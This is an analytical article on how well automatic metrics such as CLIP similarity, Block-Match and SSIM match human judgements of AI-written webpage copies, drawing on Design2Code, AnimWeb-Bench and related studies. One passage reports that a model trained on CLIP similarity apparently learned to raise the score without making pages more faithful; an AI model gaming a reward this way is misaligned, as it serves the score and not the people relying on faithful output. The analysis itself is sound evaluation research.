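The program first has to find the text on both pages. Text-recognition software made too many mistakes, so the team recolours each piece of text in the page's code, takes two extra screenshots and locates the text from the pixels that changed. An algorithm then pairs the text blocks of the two pages so that the paired texts are as similar as possible. The similarity of two texts is

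text similarity = 2 × shared characters ÷ (characters in one text + characters in the other)

"Contact us" and "Contact me" share 8 characters, counting the space, so their similarity is 16/20, or 0.8. The algorithm also tries merging neighbouring blocks, since one page may split a paragraph that the other keeps whole. It discards any pair with a similarity below 0.5 and counts both blocks as unmatched.

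Block-Match measures how much of the text on the two pages found a partner:

Block-Match = total size of matched blocks on both pages ÷ total size of all blocks on both pages

The other three metrics are averages over the matched pairs. Text is the average text similarity. Position compares the centres of the two blocks, with x and y measured as fractions of the page's width and height:

Position = 1 − max(|x_G − x_R|, |y_G − y_R|)

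A block that is too far right by a fifth of the page's width and too low by a twentieth of the page's height scores 0.8, because only the larger error counts. The Color score compares the two texts' colours with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for how different two colours look.

These definitions have some odd consequences. Suppose a reference page has four text blocks of equal size, and three outputs each copy two of them perfectly.

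| What the output does with the other two blocks | Block-Match | Text |
|---|---|---|
| leaves them out | 0.67 | 1 |
| fills them with invented text | 0.5 | 1 |
| gets their wording 80% right | 1 | 0.9 |

The third output is clearly the best copy but has the lowest Text score, because the average leaves out blocks that are missing or unrecognisable. Replacing a block with invented text lowers Block-Match more than leaving a gap, because the missing block and the invented one both count as unmatched. Color covers only the colour of text, and CLIP similarity is the only one of the five metrics that can reflect pictures, backgrounds or borders.

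### Ten systems against one baseline

For the pairwise study, 60 crowd workers in the United States compared each system's copies of 100 pages with those of a baseline, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision with a plain prompt. The ten other systems used five models, some with several prompts. "Added text" means the prompt included all the text of the original page. "Self-revision" means the model also received a screenshot of its first attempt and tried to improve it.

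The table sorts the systems by wins minus losses. The human results cover 100 pages, while the metrics are averages over all 484, multiplied by 100.

| System | Win / tie / loss | Wins − losses | CLIP | Block-Match | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 92 / 4 / 4 | 88 | 90.4 | 93.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o, self-revision | 90 / 7 / 3 | 87 | 90.1 | 92.7 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o, added text | 90 / 6 / 4 | 86 | 89.9 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
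| GPT-4V, self-revision | 76 / 9 / 15 | 61 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4V, added text | 68 / 14 / 18 | 50 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4V, plain | 63 / 11 / 26 | 37 | 86.9 | 85.8 | 80.5 |
| WebSight VLM-8B | 54 / 11 / 35 | 19 | 87.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini, added text | 45 / 16 / 39 | 6 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 70.4 |
| Design2Code-18B | 38 / 25 / 37 | 1 | 85.8 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| Gemini, self-revision | 34 / 26 / 40 | −6 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 70.1 |

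Si and colleagues don't give a rank correlation for each metric, but one can calculate it from these published numbers. Spearman's rho with wins minus losses is 0.98 for Position, 0.92 for Block-Match, 0.91 for CLIP similarity, 0.87 for Color and 0.84 for Text. CLIP similarity therefore agreed well with people at the level of whole systems, but no better than Position, which only checks whether the text blocks are in the right places.

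Ten systems are a small sample, and they are not all independent. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a rho of 0.91 with ten points runs from 0.66 to 0.98, and that assumes independence. Three of the rows are GPT-4o with different prompts, so any metric that scores GPT-4o's pages highest ranks all three nearly correctly. If each model counts once, with its prompts averaged, rho is 0.90 for CLIP similarity and only 0.60 for Block-Match, though neither figure is precise with five points.

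The study also suggests that CLIP similarity is a poor guide to smaller improvements. When GPT-4V revised its own work, its margin over the baseline rose from 37 to 61 points compared with the plain prompt. That is a large gain, and probably too large to be chance. Its CLIP similarity rose from 86.9 to 87.2. A developer who looked only at that number might well have decided that self-revision wasn't worth the extra cost. (CLIP similarities often lie close together like this, even for pages that differ a lot.)

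### The model on which the metrics disagree

CLIP similarity and Block-Match both correlate strongly with the human ranking, but their rho with each other is only 0.71. Nearly all of the disagreement is over WebSight VLM-8B, the small open model for writing webpages. The raters ranked it seventh. It is fourth by CLIP similarity and last by Block-Match, where it trails the next model by more than 20 points. Without it, both metrics have a rho of 0.98 with the human ranking.

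Si and colleagues compare WebSight with Design2Code-18B, which they trained on a fifth of the same data. Raters compared each model's pages with the baseline's, never with the other model's. WebSight did better, winning 54 comparisons and losing 35, while Design2Code-18B won 38 and lost 37. CLIP similarity, Position and Color also favour WebSight, but Block-Match and Text favour Design2Code-18B, by 22.6 and 9.8 points.

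On one page that the team shows as typical, WebSight scored higher than Design2Code-18B on Color (0.99 vs. 0.66), Position (0.91 vs. 0.63) and CLIP similarity (0.90 vs. 0.83). It scored lower on Block-Match (0.85 vs. 0.99) because it invented some of the text.

Invented text probably explains why the two metrics err in opposite directions. CLIP similarity doesn't penalise a model for making up the wording if the shapes and colours are right, because the program paints over all the words. Block-Match counts an invented paragraph against the page twice, even if it has the right size, place and colour. To someone comparing two screenshots, a paragraph with the wrong words may still look more like the original than an empty space does. The raters' judgement lies between the two metrics, as one would expect if they noticed the invented text but gave it less weight than Block-Match does.

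Assuming the two models' results are independent, the 18-point gap between WebSight and Design2Code-18B has a standard error of about 13 points, so the raters' preference could be chance. The gap between WebSight and GPT-4V with self-revision is 42 points, more than three standard errors, so CLIP similarity is very likely wrong to rank WebSight above that system.

The two metrics also disagree about stronger models. On a separate set of 80 harder pages, with a plain prompt, CLIP similarity ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of six models and GPT-4o fourth. Block-Match ranks Gemini 1.5 Pro first, Claude third and GPT-4o last. Si and colleagues collected human choices only for the original set, so we can't tell from those choices which ranking is better.

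### Predicting which page a rater will choose

Si and colleagues also tested how well the metrics predict the raters' choice on a single page. They used logistic regression, which turns the differences between two pages' scores into a probability:

P(win) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(c + w₁Δ₁ + … + w₅Δ₅))

Each Δ is the tested page's score on one metric minus the baseline page's, after the team put all the metrics on a common scale. The regression fits the weights w and the constant c to the choices in a training set. The team dropped ties, trained on half of the 100 pages and tested on the other half, with 435 remaining pairs in each.

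| Metric | Weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Block-Match | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Text | −0.35 | 0.15 |

A weight of 0.49 means that one more unit of CLIP similarity (presumably one standard deviation) multiplies a page's odds of winning by about 1.6 (e^0.49), with the other four scores held fixed. CLIP similarity therefore contains information about the raters' choices that the element-matching metrics lack, which makes sense because it is the only score that covers backgrounds and pictures. Position and Block-Match have larger weights, but the standard errors are too large to be sure of the order.

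The regression predicted 79.9% of the choices in the test set, but always guessing that the tested system wins, without looking at the pages, would do nearly as well. The ten systems together had 650 wins and 221 losses, so this guess would be right for 74.6% of the decided pairs. In a test set of 435 pairs with the same share of wins, it would be right about 325 times, compared with 348 for the regression. Picking the more frequent winner for each system would raise the accuracy only to 75.3%, because nine of the ten systems won more often than they lost.

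Together, the five metrics add about five percentage points to a rule that uses none of them. Even this gain is uncertain. With 435 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error on 79.9% would be almost 4 points either way, but these pairs aren't independent, because they come from 50 pages and all the pairs from one page share the same baseline output. If Gemini's copy of a page was terrible, probably all ten systems beat it. Since the raters agreed with one another only moderately, no metric could have come close to 100%. But the 79.9% doesn't show that CLIP similarity is good at choosing the better of two copies, especially as the figure is for all five metrics combined.

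Si and colleagues refitted the regression without Text and used it to simulate win rates on all 484 pages. The simulated rates correlate with the raters' results for the ten systems (Pearson's r of 0.975 and Kendall's tau of 0.931, counting ties as wins). However, they had fitted the regression to half of these same human choices about the same systems. Position alone, without any fitting, produces a ranking that correlates with the raters' ranking at a rho of 0.98.

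The constant in the refitted regression is 0.554, so when two pages have equal scores on all four metrics, the tested system has a predicted 64% chance of beating Gemini. The regression therefore partly reflects the fact that Gemini usually loses, which helps on these ten systems but would be misleading for a comparison between two others.

The simulated rates also suggest that CLIP similarity might fail when generated pages omit a lot of text. LLaVA 1.6-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B, two small open models, score 84.6 and 84.5 on CLIP similarity, slightly above the Gemini baseline's 84.4. But they omit so much text that their Block-Match is only 50.4 and 39.7, against Gemini's 80.2. The regression predicts that they would beat Gemini on only 28% and 26% of pages. The raters didn't compare these models. If the prediction is right, including them would have lowered CLIP similarity's agreement with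 people.

### Do raters ignore the wording?

The negative weight on Text is strange because, taken literally, it means that raters tended to choose the page with less accurate wording when two pages scored equally on everything else. Si and colleagues attribute this to people taking in the overall look of a page, such as its layout and colours and whether the content is there, and paying little attention to the exact words.

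The raters may well have ignored the wording, but that doesn't explain the negative weight on Text, which should then be close to zero. A negative weight would require them to prefer wrong words, which is implausible, and the instructions told them to compare the text first.

Text's negative weight more likely comes from its correlation with Block-Match. Both depend on how well a model reproduces the wording, and across the ten systems' averages their correlation is 0.97. A regression can't easily separate the effects of two inputs that move together, so it may give one too much weight and offset the excess with a negative weight on the other. Refitting the regression without Text lowered the weight on Block-Match from 0.74 to 0.62, which supports this explanation.

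The definition of Text could add to the problem. A page that recovers more of the original's text, with some mistakes, has a lower Text score than a page that copies a few headings perfectly and omits the rest. WebSight may matter too. Its Text average is 8 points below the baseline's, by far the largest gap among the ten systems, but it won more often than it lost. The weight on Text may therefore reflect the raters' liking for WebSight's colours and layout. The weight is also only 2.3 standard errors from zero, before allowing for pairs that share a page.

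The regression is weak evidence that people overlook the words on a page. Showing raters copies that differ only in their wording would test this directly.

Si and colleagues take the mismatch as a reason not to blindly trust human judgement as the final standard. They argue that researchers should report the element-matching metrics along with human preferences and CLIP similarity. This is reasonable because checking every word of a long page is tedious, and a copy of a shop's page with the wrong phone number is bad even if all five raters missed the error. But if any disagreement between a metric and the raters can be blamed on the raters, no human study can show that the metric is wrong. The argument is more convincing for errors that someone could verify independently, such as a wrong price, than for overall resemblance, where people's impressions are what the metric is supposed to predict.

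### Eight models from 2026

*AnimWeb-Bench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pairwise design of the Design2Code study with much newer models on a harder task. The benchmark has 124 real pages with animations, such as photos that slide in or headlines that appear letter by letter. A model receives a video of the page and the page's own images, and must write code that reproduces both the look and the movement.

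Five annotators compared eight models with a baseline, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, on 50 pages, for a total of 400 comparisons. They didn't know which model had made each page. For each pair, they judged static appearance and animation separately, and the majority verdict counted. All five had a computing degree and more than two years of web development experience.

Such annotators may be more consistent than crowd workers. Xiao, Qin and colleagues recruited five people with the same kind of background for a similar study of static pages. The five had an agreement of 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa, while the Design2Code crowd workers had a kappa of 0.46. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because the pairs in the newer study may have been easier to judge.

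To score static appearance, the program picks keyframes, the moments in the reference video when the page has settled, and finds the matching frames in the generated page's video. It compares each pair with four metrics. Zhang and colleagues correlated the difference between the two pages' scores with the human verdict, coded as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

| Metric | What it compares | Spearman's rho |
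|---|---|---|
| Structure | place, size and shape of page components | 0.737 |
| CLIP | whole frames | 0.717 |
| Text | all the text in the frame | 0.711 |
| Color | background and matched components | 0.695 |

For animation, the program tracks each component from frame to frame. The correlations with the annotators' animation verdicts were 0.735 for size, 0.716 for CLIP similarity of the components, 0.714 for position and 0.667 for velocity.

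These correlations are for single pairs of pages, which is a harder test than ranking ten averages, so 0.717 is a good result for CLIP similarity. It is even better than it looks. Because the verdict has only three values, a metric with continuous scores can't reach a rho of 1. If w, t and l are the shares of wins, ties and losses, the maximum is

√(1 − (w³ + t³ + l³))

With 50% wins, 15% ties and 35% losses (invented but plausible shares), a perfect metric would reach 0.91.

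Text has a clearly positive correlation here but a negative weight in the Design2Code regression. Both can be true because only the regression holds the other metrics constant. This version of Text also covers everything in the frame, including missing text, so it partly measures what Block-Match measures in Design2Code. Still, the result is consistent with the view that overlap between the metrics caused the negative weight.

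The differences between the four static metrics are too small to support a ranking. With 400 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a rho of 0.717 would run from about 0.67 to 0.76, which includes the other three values. Comparing two metrics on the same pairs is more precise. If their score differences correlate at 0.8 (again an assumed figure), the gap between their rhos has a standard error of about 0.02. CLIP similarity's rho differs from those of Structure and Color by about the same amount. Only the gap of 0.04 between Structure and Color approaches significance, and it would probably fall short after accounting for the pairs not being independent, since all 400 come from 50 pages and share 50 baseline outputs.

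The way the program handles missing frames may also make the metrics agree more closely with each other. One model left out a page's loading screen, so the first keyframe had no counterpart and every score fell. Every metric, including CLIP similarity, therefore partly measures whether the frame exists.

### How much the spread between models helps

The eight models' average CLIP similarity on static appearance ranges from 0.61 for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro to 0.88 for GPT-6 Astra. The annotators preferred GPT-6 Astra to the baseline on 94% of the pages, while Doubao and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost to the baseline on at least half. With gaps this large, a metric can predict many of the verdicts just by giving higher scores to pages from the better models.

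As a rough calculation, suppose the eight models' wins minus losses are evenly spaced from +90% down to −60%, and 15% of all verdicts are ties. A metric that scored each page only by which model made it would then have a correlation of about 0.54 with the verdicts. If the real spread is similar, a large part of CLIP similarity's 0.717 comes from telling models apart, and only the rest comes from telling a model's better pages from its worse ones. Correlations computed separately for each model would measure how well CLIP similarity ranks pages by the same model, and they would almost certainly be lower.

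The spread also makes ranking the models an easy test. All eight metrics, static and animated, put the eight rated models in exactly the same order, and Zhang and colleagues report that the annotators' order was nearly the same. CLIP similarity passes, but so does every other metric, including one that compares only velocities. The ranking therefore can't show that any one of them is better.

High rank correlations across models are common in this field, often with even fewer models. *SchemaGUI* (2026), a benchmark for generated user interfaces, reports a rho of 0.90 and a tau of 0.80 between people's ratings and its own overall score, which isn't CLIP similarity. Three people rated 1,200 interfaces, but these came from only five models. With five models and no ties, a rho of 0.90 means the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of neighbours. A random ranking would agree at least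 that well one time in 24. Every output that failed to display also received a human rating of zero, so models that often failed were bound to rank low, and any automatic score that gives blank pages low marks can reproduce that.

### Rival methods built on the same model

Developers have often already picked a model, so they instead want to know which method of using it gives the most faithful pages. Huang and colleagues tested four methods, each with three models. With S2C, the model writes code from the screenshot, and with CoT2C, it reasons first. DCGen splits the page into parts. The team's own method, DOne, plans the layout and collects images and icons before it writes the code. For each of 50 pages, twenty developers and designers chose which of the four copies was closest to the original, without knowing which method had made each one.

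| Method | Share of votes | CLIP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CLIP, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CLIP, Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOne | 58.6% | 0.744 | 0.684 | 0.671 |
| CoT2C | 23.3% | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.608 |
| S2C | 15.5% | 0.648 | 0.638 | 0.613 |
| DCGen | 2.6% | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.633 |

With all three models, the method with the highest CLIP similarity was also the voters' favorite. But DCGen came second on CLIP similarity every time, and the voters hardly ever chose it. Spearman's rho, calculated from the table, is 0.4 for Claude and 0.2 for each of the other two models, far below the 0.91 in the Design2Code study.

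Four methods are too few for a reliable correlation, and the vote may exaggerate the disagreement. It counted only first places, so a method that came second on every page would get no votes. DCGen's 2.6% may therefore understate its quality, though S2C got six times as many votes despite having a lower CLIP similarity with every model. Huang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to local faults in DCGen's pages, such as distorted icons and misaligned elements, which people penalised heavily but which barely affected CLIP similarity.

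## Which flaws do people see that CLIP similarity misses?

People can easily see a distorted icon or a crooked row of buttons in a full-size screenshot. CLIP processes a much smaller image, and its training task rarely depended on such details. These two factors probably explain most of what CLIP similarity misses, although there is little direct evidence for this.

### Two pixels for a line of text

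CLIP's input is only 224 pixels square. If a page 1,920 pixels wide, a common width for a desktop screen, shrinks in proportion to fit, a 16-pixel line of text keeps

16 × 224 ÷ 1,920 = 1.87 pixels

A 24-pixel icon keeps less than 3 pixels, and a button that sits 8 pixels too far left is off by less than one.

Long pages lose even more detail, because Si and colleagues resize every screenshot to a square, which squashes tall pages vertically. The 719 real pages in *WebUIBench* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) are all 1,800 pixels wide, and the tallest is 6,802 pixels high. A 16-pixel line on that page would end up about half a pixel high.

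On a page 1,920 pixels wide, each of the encoder's 49 patches covers about 274 pixels of the width, enough for a button with its label and icon. The encoder then combines all the patches into one embedding for the whole page.

A local fault may have little effect on that single embedding. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the page's embedding were the average of 49 patch embeddings, all equally long and at right angles to one another. Replacing one patch with something unrelated would lower the cosine similarity between the original and altered pages from 1 to 48/49, or about 0.98. The real encoder combines patches in a more complicated way and can give some of them much more weight. Still, a broken logo is only one part of what the embedding represents, while a person may reject the page because of the logo alone.

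### Captions rarely mention spacing

CLIP learned to match images with captions, but a caption such as "homepage of a bakery" fits a page whether or not its menu is aligned, so this training did little to make CLIP sensitive to alignment. Screenshots of user interfaces were also relatively rare in the training data, according to *UIClip* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

That team tested how well CLIP recognises bad design. A program damaged real webpages, for example by swapping colours, weakening the contrast of text or adding random noise to the spacing. CLIP then compared two screenshots and chose the one whose embedding was closer to that of a text describing a well-designed page. The test used 201 pairs of webpages and 201 pairs of screens that designers had compared. Unmodified CLIP did worse than every other model in the study, most of which performed close to chance. It also tended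 to associate dark, unreadable backgrounds with better design.

This compares a screenshot with a text, so it doesn't prove that comparing two screenshots would be equally insensitive to such flaws. Bad spacing could change a screenshot's embedding without moving it further from the embedding of the words "well-designed".

Wu, Peng and colleagues trained the same small network further on the damaged pages. With CLIP's original training method, it chose the better design in 65.4% of pairs. When they also trained it to prefer each original over its damaged copy, accuracy rose to 75.1% overall and 87.1% on the webpages. The network still received images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a shrunken page keeps enough detail for a network to detect bad spacing or contrast if it is trained to. But the program often damaged elements all over a page, so a single crooked icon could still be too small to detect.

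### Missing text and a narrow range of scores

Si and colleagues also deliberately limit what CLIP similarity can detect by painting over the text before computing it. *VisRefiner* (2026), which trains models to learn from visual differences between pages, still uses this procedure and the same version of CLIP. The paint matches the surrounding colour, so a paragraph on a white background turns white. If the generated page leaves the paragraph out, that area is white too. Missing text can therefore affect the score only indirectly, for instance when everything below it moves up.

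This may explain some strange results in Design2Code. In the table, "added text" again means that the prompt included the page's text.

| System | Block-Match | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 93.0 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, plain | 80.2 | 84.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, added text | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6-7B, plain | 50.4 | 84.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, added text | 66.1 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B, plain | 39.7 | 84.5 |
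| Idefics2-8B, self-revision | 12.3 | 78.4 |

With a plain prompt, LLaVA scores slightly higher than Gemini on CLIP similarity, even though it matches far less text. When DeepSeek-VL was given the page's text, its Block-Match rose by 26 points, but its CLIP similarity fell by 0.2. The study's raters never saw pages by LLaVA, DeepSeek-VL or Idefics2, but they would probably have noticed that half the text was missing.

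The table also shows that CLIP similarities fall within a narrow range. Across all 23 systems in the study, they span 12 points, while Block-Match spans more than 80. When Idefics2 revised its own work, it reproduced almost nothing, but its pages still averaged a CLIP similarity of 78.4. CLIP was trained on all kinds of images from the internet, so any two webpages probably have more similar embeddings than, say, a webpage and a photo of a dog.

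The CLIP scores in this study span only 12 points, so readers may dismiss a one-point difference even though it is a twelfth of the entire range. Subtracting 78.4 from each score and dividing by 12 would put them on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes such differences easier to see. But rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so LLaVA would still come out wrongly ahead of Gemini.

This has changed little with newer models. Yang, Hong and colleagues (*UI2Code^N*, 2025) and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (*CodingDINO*, 2026) trained models to write webpages from screenshots and reported both CLIP similarity and Block-Match. The table gives the lowest and highest averages in each comparison, multiplied by 100.

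| Comparison | CLIP | Block-Match |
|---|---|---|
| Design2Code, 23 systems | 78.4 to 90.4 | 12.3 to 93.0 |
| Design2Code's harder pages, 18 systems | 85.6 to 89.5 | 56.6 to 75.1 |
| Yang and colleagues, 6 models | 77.8 to 81.6 | 86.6 to 89.1 |
| Yu and colleagues, 6 models | 82.2 to 89.8 | 56.3 to 90.7 |

In the third row, Block-Match has an even narrower range than CLIP similarity, because all six models reproduce most of the text. Yang and colleagues write that models with substantially different block and position accuracy often get similar CLIP scores. Their numbers only partly support this. The six models' scores span 9.6 points on Position and 3.8 on CLIP similarity, but both metrics rank the models in the same order, apart from one tie on CLIP similarity. CLIP similarity therefore compresses the differences between these models, which is much less serious than ranking the wrong model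 first.

### The method with 26 votes

The user study by Huang and colleagues is the clearest case of people rejecting pages that scored fairly well on CLIP similarity. DCGen, which splits a page into parts, ranked second of four methods on CLIP similarity but received only 2.6% of the votes, or 26 out of 1,000 if all twenty participants voted on all 50 pages.

The element-matching metrics didn't predict this either. Huang and colleagues computed them on 50 pages with Qwen-VL-Max.

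| Method | Share of votes | Block-Match | Text | Position | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOne | 58.6% | 0.309 | 0.669 | 0.572 | 0.461 |
| CoT2C | 23.3% | 0.299 | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.031 |
| S2C | 15.5% | 0.294 | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.051 |
| DCGen | 2.6% | 0.323 | 0.645 | 0.557 | 0.061 |

DCGen has the highest Block-Match of the four and beats CoT2C on every metric, yet CoT2C got nine times as many votes. The three Color values near zero deserve little weight. They look odd because even Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision reached 0.66 in Design2Code.

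Drawing on participants' comments, Huang and colleagues suggest that people notice distorted icons and misaligned elements. In one of their examples, DCGen's copy of a product grid is visibly disorganised. Their explanation is consistent with how the metrics work, because the element-matching scores cover only text and CLIP shrinks an icon to a few pixels. The team didn't test it, but one could distort the icons on an otherwise perfect copy, measure how far CLIP similarity falls, and ask people whether they still accept the page.

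The vote counts only first places, and it has other limits. DOne's developers ran the study on pages they had selected for being rich in images and icons. This gives DOne a large advantage, because it cuts those images out of the screenshot and reuses them. The developers also don't say which of the three models produced the pages that people voted on.

DOne's presence may have hurt DCGen more than it hurt CoT2C and S2C. These three methods shared only the votes that DOne didn't win, which presumably came mostly from pages where DOne did badly. DOne and DCGen both divide the page before writing code, so a page that is hard to divide could make both do badly, and the votes would go to CoT2C and S2C. If so, DCGen would look worse in this vote than in a direct comparison with either CoT2C or S2C. The study is good evidence that people disliked DCGen's pages more than CLIP similarity suggests,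 but 2.6% probably overstates how much.

### Small repairs to the same page

Developers often need to compare two versions of one page, such as a draft and its revision, where the differences are small and local. *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that repeatedly compare their page with the target and rewrite the code. These revisions often fix one thing and break another. In one case, GPT-5.2 corrected the colour of a switch and the length of the top bar but made the cookie notice the wrong size.

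The team tested whether an image-embedding score could track changes like these. They used SigLIP 2, a newer Google encoder that, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text. They picked 40 pairs of consecutive versions in which some aspect of the page had clearly changed, and compared each pair by eye. In 17 of the 40, the similarity to the target hardly changed or moved in the opposite direction to the improvement or decline they saw.

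That is a failure rate of 42.5% (95% confidence interval about 29% to 58%), which is high for pairs chosen because the change was clear. Xiong and colleagues don't define "nearly unchanged" or say how many of the 17 scores moved the wrong way. A score that falls when a page improves slightly is a bigger problem than one that rises very slightly. They also made the visual judgements themselves, in an appendix that explains why they didn't use CLIP. It isn't clear whether they knew the scores at the time. They accept that CLIP similarity is useful for coarse differences between models, which fits the high correlations in the Design2Code and AnimWeb-Bench studies.

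Another way to test CLIP similarity on small differences is to train a model with it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same page and is trained to produce more like the highest-scoring ones. If the score reflects what makes one attempt better than another, the model should improve. When Yang and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the score, their model became worse on both Design2Code and a second benchmark. When they used an AI judge's ratings instead, it improved.

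An AI judge also measured the final results, which favours the model trained on such ratings, but that doesn't easily explain why the model trained on CLIP similarity fell below its starting point. It most likely learned to raise CLIP similarity without making the pages more faithful. Training a model on a score is a more demanding test of the score than ranking finished pages with it, because training can exploit any weakness, including ones that seldom matter in ordinary use.

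### Larger images, crops and newer encoders

Using larger images should reduce the blur. Xiong and colleagues used a version of SigLIP 2 that takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and divides them into 1,024 patches, about 21 times as many as the usual CLIP. A 16-pixel line on a 1,920-pixel page shrinks to 4.3 pixels in this version, compared with 1.87 in the usual CLIP. The score still failed on 17 of the 40 pairs, so higher resolution and a newer encoder don't solve the problem. They may reduce it, but the team didn't run the older CLIP on the same pairs for comparison.

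*SigLIP 2* (2025) also describes variants that keep an image's proportions and accept different numbers of patches. This avoids squashing long pages, but the number of patches still limits the detail. For a page three times as tall as it is wide, 1,024 patches of 16 pixels allow an image about 290 pixels wide. If the original page was 1,920 pixels wide, a line of text 16 pixels high would shrink to 2.4 pixels. One of these variants scored higher with 676 patches than with 64 on every benchmark compared, but those benchmarks test image classification and image-text matching, not whether the model's similarity scores agree with people's judgements of webpages.

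Size alone doesn't seem to help much with detecting design flaws. Wu, Peng and colleagues also tested MetaCLIP, which is about six times as large as the CLIP model they started from and was trained on about six times as much data. It chose the better design less often than the smaller CLIP did after training on damaged pages.

Cropping keeps more detail without a new encoder. UIClip shrinks a screenshot until its shorter side is 224 pixels, slides a square window along the longer side and averages the embeddings. A page of 1,920 by 5,760 pixels gives four windows. This prevents squashing, but the text is still 1.87 pixels high, and a flaw in one window counts for about a quarter of the average. The average also ignores the order of the windows, so it loses some information about where things are. The paper doesn't test the windows separately from the rest of the system.

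Smaller crops would preserve small text. A full-size screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes 45 crops of 224 by 224 pixels to cover. But an extra banner at the top of the generated page would move everything below it down, so most crops taken at the same positions on the two pages would no longer show the same content. A program therefore has to find the matching regions first. AnimWeb-Bench does this for animated components, and CLIP similarity between the matched components correlated well with people's verdicts on animation. However, the study didn't compare this with CLIP similarity between whole frames on the same verdicts.

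Lin and colleagues tested a different way to make layout easier to detect. Their program removes all text and styling from a page and draws each element as a block, coloured by type. An encoder such as CLIP then compares these sketches. Three front-end experts ranked the pages that five models made for 100 tasks, and the researchers correlated each expert's ranking with several versions of the team's score. The element scores in the table cover the text, font colour and background colour of matched elements.

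| Score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| CLIP and sketches | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CLIP and element scores | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| All three | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Adding sketches to CLIP similarity didn't improve agreement with any of the experts. The sketches helped only when combined with the element scores, and then by 0.02 to 0.05. Lin and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and differences this small could be due to chance. In these results, measuring the text and colours of individual elements helped more than giving the encoder a simpler picture of the layout.

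## Do other image metrics agree better with people?

CLIP similarity compresses a whole page into one embedding, which hides small faults. Older image metrics compare two screenshots position by position, so they can detect a fault anywhere on the page. However, researchers mostly developed them to compare photographs with compressed, noisy or blurred copies, which line up exactly with the originals. Generated webpages rarely line up exactly with the pages they are meant to reproduce.

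### How the alternatives work

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference in brightness between pixels at the same position:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ|xᵢ − yᵢ|

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and identical images have a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0. MAE weights every pixel equally, so large areas affect it most. If a 24 by 24 pixel icon is missing from a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, MAE rises by at most 0.07.

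Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) uses the mean squared error (MSE), which squares each difference before averaging:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

A higher PSNR is better. The survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025) notes that PSNR adds no information to MSE unless the images have different brightness ranges. But PSNR can rank images differently from MAE, because squaring gives more weight to large pixel differences. Suppose one copy of a page has a background 25 levels too dark everywhere, and another has slightly displaced text, so that 5% of its pixels flip between black and white. The displaced text scores better on MAE (12.75 against 25), while the dark background scores better on PSNR (20.2 against 13.0).

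Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one image into the other, if one thinks of brightness as piles of earth. Wan, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *MRWeb*, convert it into a similarity from 0 to 1, the normalised earth mover's distance (NEMD):

NEMD = 1 − distance ÷ largest possible distance from the reference

They get the largest distance by moving every pixel to its farthest brightness value, 0 or 255. This suggests that the "work" is changing a pixel's brightness, not moving it across the page. If so, NEMD compares only how much of each shade the two pages contain, and a page with its sections in the wrong order would get a perfect score. But the team also describes the metric as capturing spatial differences, so this reading may be wrong.

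The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both images:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) ÷ ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Differences in edges lower SSIM a lot, but differences in flat areas lower it very little. For example, a white window compared with a light grey one, 25 levels darker, scores 0.99.

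Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images, so lower is better. It runs both images through a neural network trained on photographs and compares the network's internal features at each position in several layers. The features are weighted to match people's judgements of small, distorted image patches. LPIPS can give a low score to two textures that look alike even if their pixels differ, but those patches were mostly photographic, whereas webpages consist largely of text and flat colour.

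### A page shifted by 20 pixels

A hypothetical white page is 1,000 pixels high and has ten full-width black bars in place of lines of text. Each bar is 16 pixels high, and a new one starts every 100 pixels. In one copy of the page, every bar is 20 pixels lower. Another copy is blank. The table gives both copies' scores, calculated with SSIM windows of 11 by 11 pixels and the brightness-only version of NEMD.

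| | Shifted page | Blank page |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (lower is better) | 81.6 | 40.8 |
| PSNR | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| NEMD | 1 | 0.84 |

MAE, PSNR and SSIM all give the blank page a better score than the shifted page, although a person would call the shifted page nearly perfect and the blank one useless. None of the shifted bars overlaps its old position, so each counts as two errors, because black is missing from the old position and appears in the new one. The blank page has only the first error.

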